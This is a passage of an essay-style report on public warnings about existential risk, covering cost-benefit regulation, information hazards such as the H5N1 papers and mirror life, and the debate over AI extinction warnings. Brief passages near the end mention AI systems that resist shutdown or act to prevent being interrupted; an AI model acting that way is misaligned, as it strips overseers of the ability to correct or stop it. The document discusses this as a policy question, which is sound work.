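- more power for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that reviews regulations, to weigh costs against benefits and set priorities;
- a public website giving the probability of each risk, simple enough at the top for a high-school student and more technical underneath.

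Some American safety rules cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while some rules on carcinogens cost well over $10 million. Supporters of leaving such decisions to experts cited an estimate that the government could save another 60,000 lives a year by spending the same money differently. From 2009 to 2012, Sunstein had a chance to put some of these ideas into practice when he ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

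These proposals fall well short of the guardianship that Robert Dahl attacked. Kuran and Sunstein rejected rule by technical experts as firmly as rule by opinion poll. They thought the public may reasonably mind some deaths more than others, as long as it knows the facts. Oppenheimer would have approved of the website. Kuran and Sunstein also suggested keeping reviewers anonymous, because scientists worry about their reputations like everyone else. Existential risks are among the hardest events to predict, and the two noted that where events are hard to predict, experts with scientific models can be more overconfident than laypeople who know how little they know.

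Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, applied this approach to extinction in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). Posner wanted regulators to use cost-benefit analysis for catastrophic risks, as Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, notes. One of his cases was a particle accelerator that a few physicists had feared might create a kind of matter capable of destroying the planet. He valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion, a figure he considered conservative. If the chance of disaster was one in ten million a year, the expected cost was:

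$600 trillion × 1/10,000,000 = $60 million a year

Regulators could then compare this with the value of the experiments. When nobody knew the probability, he suggested calculating how large a reduction in risk would justify the spending. A government that spends $6 million a year to prevent a $600 trillion disaster, and thinks that is the right amount, is acting as if the spending removed a risk of about one in 100 million a year. People can then judge whether that figure is believable.

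Posner also discussed a federal board to review dangerous research projects, a centre for assessing catastrophic risks, an international agency to police biological weapons, and better scientific training for lawyers. Some of his ideas were harsher, such as limits on what foreign students could study and wider police powers.

The arithmetic is useful because people have to state their assumptions to do it, but the result depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. Spread over the 6.4 billion people alive in 2004, $600 trillion comes to less than $100,000 each, while American environmental regulators at the time valued a life at about $6 million. Their figure would raise the expected cost of the accelerator from $60 million a year to about $3.8 billion, and neither sum counts future generations. Physicists can't say which value of a life is right, so Dahl's objection applies to Posner's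 method too, although a published calculation at least lets outsiders see the moral judgement and dispute it.

### Mistakes or values?

In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argued that he had misunderstood what people were afraid of because he left out "cultural cognition", the tendency to see risks in ways that fit one's picture of a good society. For example, someone who admires enterprise and self-reliance may see much less danger in a nuclear power station than someone who distrusts big business.

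Kahan later contrasted three accounts of how people judge risk. The first is that people weigh costs and benefits reasonably well, and emotion is just a by-product. Sunstein's is that people try to weigh costs and benefits but let emotion distort the result. Kahan's own is that people are often judging what an activity stands for, and emotion helps them see what their values imply. A parent who fears handguns may be reacting to the way of life they stand for as well as to the number of deaths they cause.

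This explains why fights over guns, climate change and nuclear power mostly set one part of the public against another, a pattern that Sunstein's theory has trouble with. If public fears were simply errors that human minds tend to make, most people would err in the same direction and experts would disagree with them. Kahan and colleagues concluded that when experts overrule the public's fears, they also overrule people's ideas about how to live.

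Sunstein (2006) replied in the same journal with *Misfearing*, which argued that cultural cognition results from people's limited ability to reason and is not an alternative to it. People pick up beliefs about danger from those around them, much as they do in a cascade. Sunstein agreed that officials should respect people's values, but thought it "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that worldviews also shape experts' judgements of risk, and that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing everyone else's.

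Kahan's group spent the next ten years testing Sunstein's reply that cultural cognition came from lazy thinking. If Sunstein was right, careful thinkers should agree more with one another and with the experts. Kahan reported the opposite in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016). On climate change, fracking and concealed handguns, the people most inclined to slow, deliberate reasoning were the most divided. He thought they were using their reasoning ability to defend their group's beliefs. Not all of this has held up. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample.

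Even if Kahan is right about who is most divided, Sunstein's main point still holds, because a clever person who argues well for a false belief about the climate is still wrong. Kahan's finding would, however, give us less reason to hope that more education would bring people together or that experts are immune to the same mistake.

Whether Sunstein or Kahan has the better case on existential risk depends on whether the question is technical or moral, a distinction Dahl draws. Sunstein's case is stronger on whether an engineered virus could kill everyone, and Kahan's is stronger on how much medical progress to give up for a small reduction in that risk. But a citizen who says "this research is too dangerous" is answering both questions at once, and an official can't correct the factual answer without first separating it from the moral one.

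Kahan, though an opponent of Sunstein's, also suggested a better argument for Sunstein's programme than Sunstein had made: its best defence might be that it avoids conflict (Balkinization law blog, 2005). People who would fight bitterly over whose way of life the law should endorse may be able to live with a rule based on a dull calculation. On this view, experts should decide because public argument about risk so easily turns into a fight about identity.

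### Insiders or a mass audience

Some people who work on existential risk have reached a similar conclusion for practical reasons. They already believe the danger is serious and are deciding whom to tell. A few hundred people in companies, ministries and funding bodies make many of the early decisions about a new technology. Spending an afternoon with one of them may do more good than reaching a million people with a slogan, because it leaves time to explain the evidence and the caveats.

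*The Fidelity Model of Spreading Ideas* (2017), written by Kerry Vaughan for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes using evidence to do the most good, argues that complicated ideas lose their caveats and become stranger as they pass through the mass media, and that the garbled version is hard to correct afterwards. A mass audience might also split along party lines, which Kahan's work gives some reason to expect, or ask for the wrong thing. People alarmed about AI could demand protection for their jobs, or a national programme to build it before China does. Politicians who met that demand might then feel that they had dealt with AI.

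Scott Alexander raised another concern in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. People worried about AI had some influence inside AI companies because they often shared social circles with the people building it. An open campaign against the companies might turn these colleagues into enemies, as environmentalists and the oil industry became long ago.

The weakness of relying on insiders is that nobody chose them. Sunstein's regulators answer to a president and the courts and must publish their reasons, but people who quietly advise AI companies answer to nobody outside those companies. The public can't tell whether these advisers are influencing the companies or have just grown used to having access. Private warnings can also backfire. Some of the people who took early warnings about AI most seriously later founded AI companies.

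The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found in 2000, at first wrote mainly for specialists and later turned to the public. For most of its first two decades, it worked on the mathematics of making a machine smarter than people without losing control of it. In 2018 it decided to keep much of its research unpublished by default, and in 2020 it reported that its main research programme had largely failed.

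In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy would now come first, public communication second and technical research third. MIRI thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, so it wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The public and policymakers had also been more willing to discuss the danger in 2023 than MIRI expected. In May 2024 MIRI's Gretta Duleba published a communications strategy whose stated aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. She argued that lawmakers would pass strong enough laws only if they truly understood that the technology would kill everyone, including their own children. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone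 Dies*, which made the argument for general readers and became a bestseller.

MIRI's reasons show that people often disagree about publicity because they disagree about how drastic the remedy has to be. Someone who thinks that better testing and a few careful companies could make AI safe has good reason to stay on friendly terms with those companies. But those who think only a worldwide halt will work need governments to close down a rich and popular industry, and advisers cannot arrange that while voters are indifferent.

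Others had been arguing on the field's own forums for going public. Katja Grace, in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), complained that people who expected AI to be catastrophic had hardly considered trying to slow it down, and doubted that others would be so hard to convince. Holly Elmore, who organised protests for a pause in AI development, argued in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023) that the field had neglected the public in favour of insiders. She thought that people could support a pause without knowing how a neural network works, and that outside pressure would make the insiders' milder proposals look reasonable.

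Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, more bluntly accused people in the field of privately wanting AI development to stop while publicly asking for much less, in *Lying Is Cowardice, Not Strategy* (2023). The insider strategy can also create false calm, through a process like the one Kuran and Sunstein describe. If worried experts soften their views to seem respectable, officials will conclude that experts are not very worried, and the next expert will have even more reason to keep quiet.

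In *A Case for Courage, When Speaking of AI Danger* (2025), Soares reports that in his experience officials responded better when he stated the danger plainly than when he hedged. This is some evidence that bluntness doesn't put people off, but officials who agree to discuss extinction with the head of MIRI are hardly typical, and their reactions are a poor guide to how a mass audience would respond. MIRI also mostly asks that audience to accept one remedy, as Einstein's committee did in 1946, so even if everyone accepted it, we wouldn't know whether they had understood the alternatives.

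## The case that publicity can spread the danger

A public warning about a dangerous technology reaches voters, but it also reaches anyone who wants to cause the disaster or own the technology first. In 2018, MIRI decided to keep much of its research unpublished because it worried that the results might help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. People can hold this kind of worry and still trust nearly everyone in the audience, because a handful of people is enough to do the harm. Some of the officials who resisted Operation Candor had a different fear, about what millions of ordinary citizens would demand.

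### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave this worry a vocabulary. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either does harm or enables someone to do it. His long list of types includes three that matter most for public warnings:

- Data hazard. Specific details create the risk, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or the blueprint for a hydrogen bomb.
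- Idea hazard. A general idea is enough for someone with the skill to work out the rest. The idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission was one, and proof that such a bomb worked was valuable to the next country that tried.
- Attention hazard. The facts are already public, but somebody points to them. A person who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and a public debate about a country's worst weakness shortens the search.

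An editor can deal with a data hazard by leaving out the data, but that doesn't work for an attention hazard, because a public debate about engineered viruses has to mention them.

Bostrom thought that the best response to an information hazard was often to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, rather than to keep quiet. Clumsy secrecy can backfire, since an enemy who notices a government hiding an idea learns that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's rather dull memoir, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom also cited the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders defend secrecy partly because their own power depends on it. But Bostrom acknowledged that studying existential risk might do more harm than good.

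### The al-Qaeda memo

The best-known example of an attention hazard is a message about chemical and biological weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, sent to its military chief, Muhammad Atif, in April 1999. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program* quotes al-Zawahiri as writing that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention", by repeatedly voicing concern about how easy they were to make. The two men started a programme the next month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The message comes from two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, and which the seller said came from Atif's office. Cullison described their contents in *The Atlantic* in 2004.

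This is unusually direct evidence, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to credit his enemies with the idea. It is still one man's account, and George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Al-Zawahiri also did not specify in the quoted passage which warnings he meant. He may have been thinking of a television appearance in November 1997 in which William Cohen, the American defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population.

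Cohen was greatly exaggerating. Even the American and Soviet governments, with large teams of specialists, had found biological weapons difficult to make. Al-Qaeda's first scientist failed to get what he needed, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and the invasion forced him to abandon his laboratory. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further along than intelligence agencies had realised, but no evidence has emerged that al-Qaeda ever had a usable weapon.

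Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so the standard example only partly fits it. *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (Carnegie Endowment, 2006) reported that Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, argued that the threat had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" for a decade. An accurate broadcast would have explained how hard these weapons were to produce, which would have helped viewers understand the risk and probably made the weapons less interesting to al-Zawahiri.

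*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives an older example, in which a ban drew attention to the weapons it covered. When Western powers publicly renounced germ warfare in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan took this as a sign that those powers thought biological weapons were useful, and went on to develop and use them.

How much a warning helps enemies depends on who they are. Lewis and colleagues point out that if the only likely enemies are a few sophisticated ones, publishing an easily discovered idea does little harm, because they probably know it already. Oppenheimer made this argument to people who feared that candour would help the Soviet Union. It doesn't work when the likely enemies are numerous and unskilled, since many of them would never have thought of the idea themselves.

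### The bird-flu papers

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass easily from person to person. Fouchier called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by another method. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

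The American government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The board had no legal power over either journal. In late 2011 it recommended, unanimously according to *Biosafety, Biosecurity, and Bioethics*, that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. This would warn health officials that H5N1 could start a pandemic without showing people who wanted to start one how to do it. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

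In March the board looked at revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side:

| | Majority of 12 | Minority of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | No, because the altered virus did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Yes, because it seemed to be both |
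| Would publication help public health? | Yes, it could help officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines | Not soon, because existing surveillance could not catch such a virus in time |

The majority also feared that other countries would stop sharing information if the United States appeared to be holding back useful results. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction was unworkable because there was no good international system for passing the details to those who needed them and no agency would take on the job. The Dutch government then held up Fouchier's paper under export-control laws, as CIDRAP's *NIH Endorses Recommendation to Publish H5N1 Studies* (2012) reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

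By the time the board first met, Fouchier had already announced the general finding. The *New York Times* soon warned of "an engineered doomsday". Withholding the methods could reduce the data hazard, but it was too late to reduce the attention hazard, and the argument over withholding them made it worse. No attack based on either paper has come to light. That is only weak evidence that the majority was right, because an attack was never likely in any one year.

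The board concluded that officials should deal with such problems before an experiment begins, not when a paper is ready to print. American policy moved in that direction. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a series of rules from 2012 to 2024 that required extra review before the government funded the riskiest work. The 2024 policy still did not cover privately funded research, and it dropped an earlier condition that scientists should not create a pandemic virus that was unlikely to arise naturally.

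### When one person is enough

Fouchier needed a journal to publish his work, and two governments tried to influence what it printed. Often, though, a single person can release dangerous information without anyone's help. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) showed that this makes release too likely even when everyone means well.

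Suppose that 20 researchers know the same dangerous fact, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, and each decides alone. The chance that all 20 keep quiet is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36 per cent. The chance that someone publishes is therefore:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

The decision falls to whoever most underestimates the danger. For the group's chance of a mistake to fall to 5 per cent, each researcher could be wrong in only about one of every 390 such decisions.

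Openness helps when the aim is to catch mistakes in a plan, because a single person can find a flaw, just as a single person can let out a secret.

Bostrom and colleagues suggested several remedies. Researchers can discuss the decision with one another first. If they can't do that safely, each can take the fact that nobody else has published as a sign that the others see a danger. They can also leave the decision to a vote or an institution. If the 20 researchers published only when a majority thought it safe, the chance of a mistake would drop below one in a billion.

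That figure depends on the researchers making their mistakes independently, and people with the same training may not. The biosecurity board's 12–6 split is a more realistic picture of expert judgement. Its members had read the same papers and still disagreed about what the virus could do.

Deferring to colleagues has a drawback too. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have backed him. But outsiders can't vote on whether to release a secret unless someone tells them what it is. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that people who act alone have usually done good. Letting insiders act alone can also make it likely that a real danger gets reported.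 If each of 20 insiders has only a 5 per cent chance of daring to report it, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Its staff believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite. They could have argued against secrecy without explaining the mechanism, as Oppenheimer did in 1953.

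### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists publicly warned against making mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist, in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024). The molecules of living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. The immune systems of people, animals and perhaps plants might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections.

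Nobody could build a mirror cell at the time, but the group thought it might become possible in 10 to 30 years. Some of its members had spent years working towards it, partly out of curiosity and partly because mirror cells might produce useful drugs. In an article for Think Global Health, members of the group wrote that once the technology existed, it would be hard to stop a determined person from misusing it, and they doubted that built-in safety features would hold. They spoke up early because they hoped a warning would keep the technical barriers high.

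A group that wants to cause as much harm as possible now knows about mirror bacteria. The scientists published a 300-page technical report on the subject and acknowledged that extremists might be interested. But the people closest to making a mirror bacterium in 2024 were well-meaning scientists who had not realised it was dangerous, and private warnings might have missed some of them. This reason for publicity barely applied to Cohen's television appearance, because hardly anyone watching was about to make anthrax by mistake.

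A harder objection is that the evidence is indirect, because nobody can test how an immune system responds to a mirror bacterium until one exists. In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar in California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined the group in saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Some research that could settle the question might also bring mirror life closer. Medicine would also suffer if funders became nervous about everything with "mirror" in its name. The group wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, since these can't reproduce, but admitted that it did not know exactly which research to allow.

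By the spring of 2025 the group's members knew of no scientist who still had mirror life as a long-term goal, though they would not necessarily have heard about a secret project. They had planned a conference in Paris for June, with later meetings in Manchester and Singapore, and the US National Academies had begun an independent study. The response was quick, and stopping was unusually easy because the work was at least a decade from success, few people were doing it, and no large industry depended on it. The restraint was voluntary, and the scientists wanted governments to turn it into lasting policy.

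### Did warnings speed up AI?

Stopping AI would have been far more expensive, and some people think that warnings about it encouraged its development instead. They argue that anyone who says a machine could become powerful enough to threaten humanity is also saying that it would be the most valuable machine ever built. Ambitious people may pay more attention to the value than to the danger.

There is some evidence that publicity can spread the danger. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by MIRI under its earlier name. Thiel became one of their first major backers. Legg was already worried about AI, and the next year he named it as his number one risk for the century. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and MIRI donor, invested in DeepMind and later led the first large funding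 round for Anthropic.

OpenAI's founding also fits the pattern. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May, in an email made public years later in a lawsuit, he told Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They announced OpenAI that December. In 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

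Altman was needling a critic, and founders have reason to say they had to build a technology before someone worse did, since that sounds better than saying they wanted to be rich and famous. The emails are stronger evidence because he wrote them at the time, but they were part of an attempt to win Musk's support.

It is much harder to say what would have happened without the warnings. A neural network's success at recognising images in 2012 had already convinced large companies that the technology would be profitable. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, months before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of AI to a wide audience. Google researchers also invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If OpenAI had never existed, Google or another company would probably have built similar systems, perhaps a few years later.

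The examples are also selective. People remember the worried reader who founded an AI company and forget the one who became a safety researcher or chose another career. Working out the overall effect would require counting all of them and estimating how much each sped up or slowed down the field. The effect of commercial success is much easier to trace. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red".

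Most of the influence in these stories passed through conferences, private emails and conversations among wealthy people, so the stories give at least as much reason for caution about warning insiders as about warning the public. The physicist Joseph Rotblat followed similar reasoning in 1939. When he realised that a uranium bomb might be possible, he at first resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he told colleagues because he feared that Germany would build one. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering Britain's bomb project, though historians usually give more credit to a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in 1940. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project and signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in 1955.

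### Warnings without instructions

The usual reply to these worries is that people can describe a danger without explaining how to cause it. Voters deciding whether their government should pay for bird-flu experiments need to know how deadly the virus is, how often laboratories have accidents, what the work might achieve and whether there are safer ways to achieve it, but they don't need a list of mutations. For many dangers this reply is good enough. A warning that leaves out the technical details can also be more accurate than Cohen's warning with the bag of sugar.

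The case for withholding details is less convincing when the public has to decide whether to believe the warning. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence for safety. Other laboratories eventually obtained samples and found, as Lewis and colleagues recount, that an existing antitoxin did work, so secrecy had delayed the correction of a mistake. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who later joined the mirror-life warning, left citations out of part of *Inoculating Science Against Potential Pandemics and Information Hazards* (2018) because he thought each new pointer to hazardous material made it easier to find. His caution is reasonable, but readers have to take his word for the danger.

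Sometimes the public can't discuss a remedy without hearing the dangerous idea itself. One proposal for slowing AI is to limit the computing power that companies may use to train a model. To judge it, voters have to know that models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. When OpenAI researchers published measurements of that relationship in 2020, they also gave competitors valuable guidance on how to build more capable models.

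## The case that extinction warnings mislead the public

Some academics and journalists argue that talk of extinction gives the public a false picture of AI. They think it makes people worry about a catastrophe that may never come, while some people are already losing their jobs, their privacy and occasionally their liberty because of AI systems.

### The complaint in 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed it. The next month the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

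*Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price's reply to a *Nature* editorial, quotes the editorial's main charges. The editors called stories about existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. They thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, reports that the editors also feared this image would encourage countries to race one another for military AI, and that a small group of executives would dominate the discussion.

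Alex Hanna, a researcher on AI and labour, and the linguist Emily Bender gave the fullest list of harms they thought people were overlooking, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The list included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software used to cheat workers of their wages. Companies were laying people off and rehiring them at lower pay to correct the machines' output. Poorly paid contractors were reading traumatic material so that chatbots would not repeat it. Hanna and Bender accused corporate laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to turn regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

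The critics say that the danger is speculative, and that talking about it hides harms people are suffering now and flatters the companies. A reader can accept one of these charges and reject the others. For example, a warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and a baseless warning might not distract anyone from current harms.

Hanna and Bender called extinction warnings speculative partly because they had a low opinion of the technology. They compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toys, and said the models could not reason. That view is far less plausible now than when they wrote. But their list of harms doesn't depend on it, because a false face-recognition match can put the wrong person in jail whether or not any machine can reason.

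### The warnings of September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the industry was "gambling with our lives". His post passed 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the episode as a doom loop.

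The critics responded within days. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the institute where Hanna works, said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that the claims were overblown. Lind (2026) likened the warnings to panic over Covid in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. The American left was divided. In *The Nation*, Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation, while the socialist magazine *Jacobin* published one of the longest attacks on the warnings.

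In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour argued that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers may find it convenient to say that a model "wants" something, but he thought this only described its behavior. A goal that exists only in a description, he argued, can't cause the model to acquire other goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

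This argument is flawed because planning doesn't require an inner life. A route planner has no desires, but unlike a thermostat, it works out intermediate stops on the way to a destination. If a system reliably finds the steps that lead to some result, and one of those steps is to prevent anyone from interrupting it, people have a problem regardless of what philosophers call its goal. Seymour's argument does give readers a reason to ask how often real systems behave this way, and experiments are needed to find out.

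The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that journalists had hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from and had assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Bender made a similar complaint about how journalists decided who counted as an expert. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thought that Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues believed but not to judge whether machines could wipe out a species. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he said that he had never seen anyone in Coxon's camp convincingly explain the last step to extinction.

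This point about expertise is fair. People who train models may know what the next one will be able to do, but they have no special knowledge of epidemics, power grids or how armies respond to an attack. The same point applies to the critics, few of whom work in those fields either.

### Do the warnings sell AI?

In 2023 *Nature*'s editors hinted that the warnings were a deliberate trick, but by 2026 several critics had dropped that suggestion. Seymour did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, Marcus saw good reason to think people at the companies believed what they said, and Ball suspected the industry had come to believe its own myth. Coxon, who had left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, pointed out that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

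Critics now focus mostly on the effect of the warnings. Seymour used the term "criti-hype", which the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour thought the warnings helped sell AI as a machine worth enormous investment, much as they had helped justify founding OpenAI in 2015. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) made the point for the business readers of *Fortune*.

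Investors' behavior gives some support to this. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, described the prospect of an apocalypse as "surprisingly bullish". AFP's *AI doomsday warnings unlikely to slow IPOs but questions linger* (2026) reported that the alarm would probably not delay AI companies' plans to sell shares to the public. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, reported that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, although Altman called a listing of OpenAI "ill-advised".

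Marcus went further and wrote that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" every time someone warns of doom. But investors may not believe the warnings, or may expect to make their money before anything goes wrong. Showing that warnings attract money would require comparing companies that issue them with equally capable companies that don't.

Koopman (2026), in *Blackmail, deception and extinction*, reported that Anthropic's prospectus for investors had 92 pages on risks, including human extinction and systems that resist shutdown. The prospectus is a poor guide to whether the company intended these warnings as criti-hype, because American law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and shareholders may sue a company that leaves one out.

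Swoboda and colleagues also found the theory odd because industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. In 2024 whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to publicize those risks would be unlikely to do this. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, which was also building AI, argued that present-day problems deserved the attention, so Meta evidently saw no commercial need to frighten people.

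AI could still be an exception, because the ability that would make it dangerous could also make it useful. Nobody wants a deadlier cigarette, but a customer might reasonably think that a machine able to outwit humanity could also do ordinary work, such as running a warehouse.

Gebru's version of the charge is easier to check, because lobbying leaves records. She said that executives such as Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were marketing their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. In November she appeared on a podcast hosted by Gil Duran, who asked in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026) whether the apocalypse was a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and power. If a company warned of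 extinction in public but worked privately against both new safety rules and ordinary lawsuits, that would be good evidence for Gebru's view of that company, although it would not show that the danger was imaginary.

### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Price's reply to *Nature* addresses the charge of speculation. He is not neutral, since he helped found a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. He argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, a rule he sums up as "big bang, low bar".

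How much proof people ask for depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Emergency departments treat many people with chest pain as possible heart attack patients, because missing a heart attack is much worse than testing someone with indigestion. Criminal courts require strong proof, and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued for hours that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials were scornful, and the company's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management had put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000, while engineers put it at about one in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' estimate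 was far closer. The example is a little selective, because few people remember the launches that engineers delayed over unfounded worries.

For a standard of acceptable risk, Price turned to commercial aviation. Airlines make roughly 100,000 flights a day, and he assumed about three serious accidents a year:

3 ÷ (100,000 × 365) ≈ 1 in 12 million

He rounded this to one in ten million and called it a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might destroy the species, since human extinction would be much worse than an airliner crash.

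In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. That is 500,000 times Price's limit, and Hubinger's figure is over a million times the limit. The comparison is rough, because the aviation figure is for a single flight and comes from accident records, while the researchers were guessing about an event that has never happened.

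But the guesses could be very bad and the risk would still clear the bar. Suppose a critic is 99.9 per cent sure that they are worthless and that the true risk is zero. The remaining 0.1 per cent leaves:

0.001 × 0.05 = 1 in 20,000

That is still 500 times the aviation limit. To get below that limit, the critic would have to be almost perfectly certain. Price doubts that anyone has grounds for such certainty when leading scientists in the field disagree.

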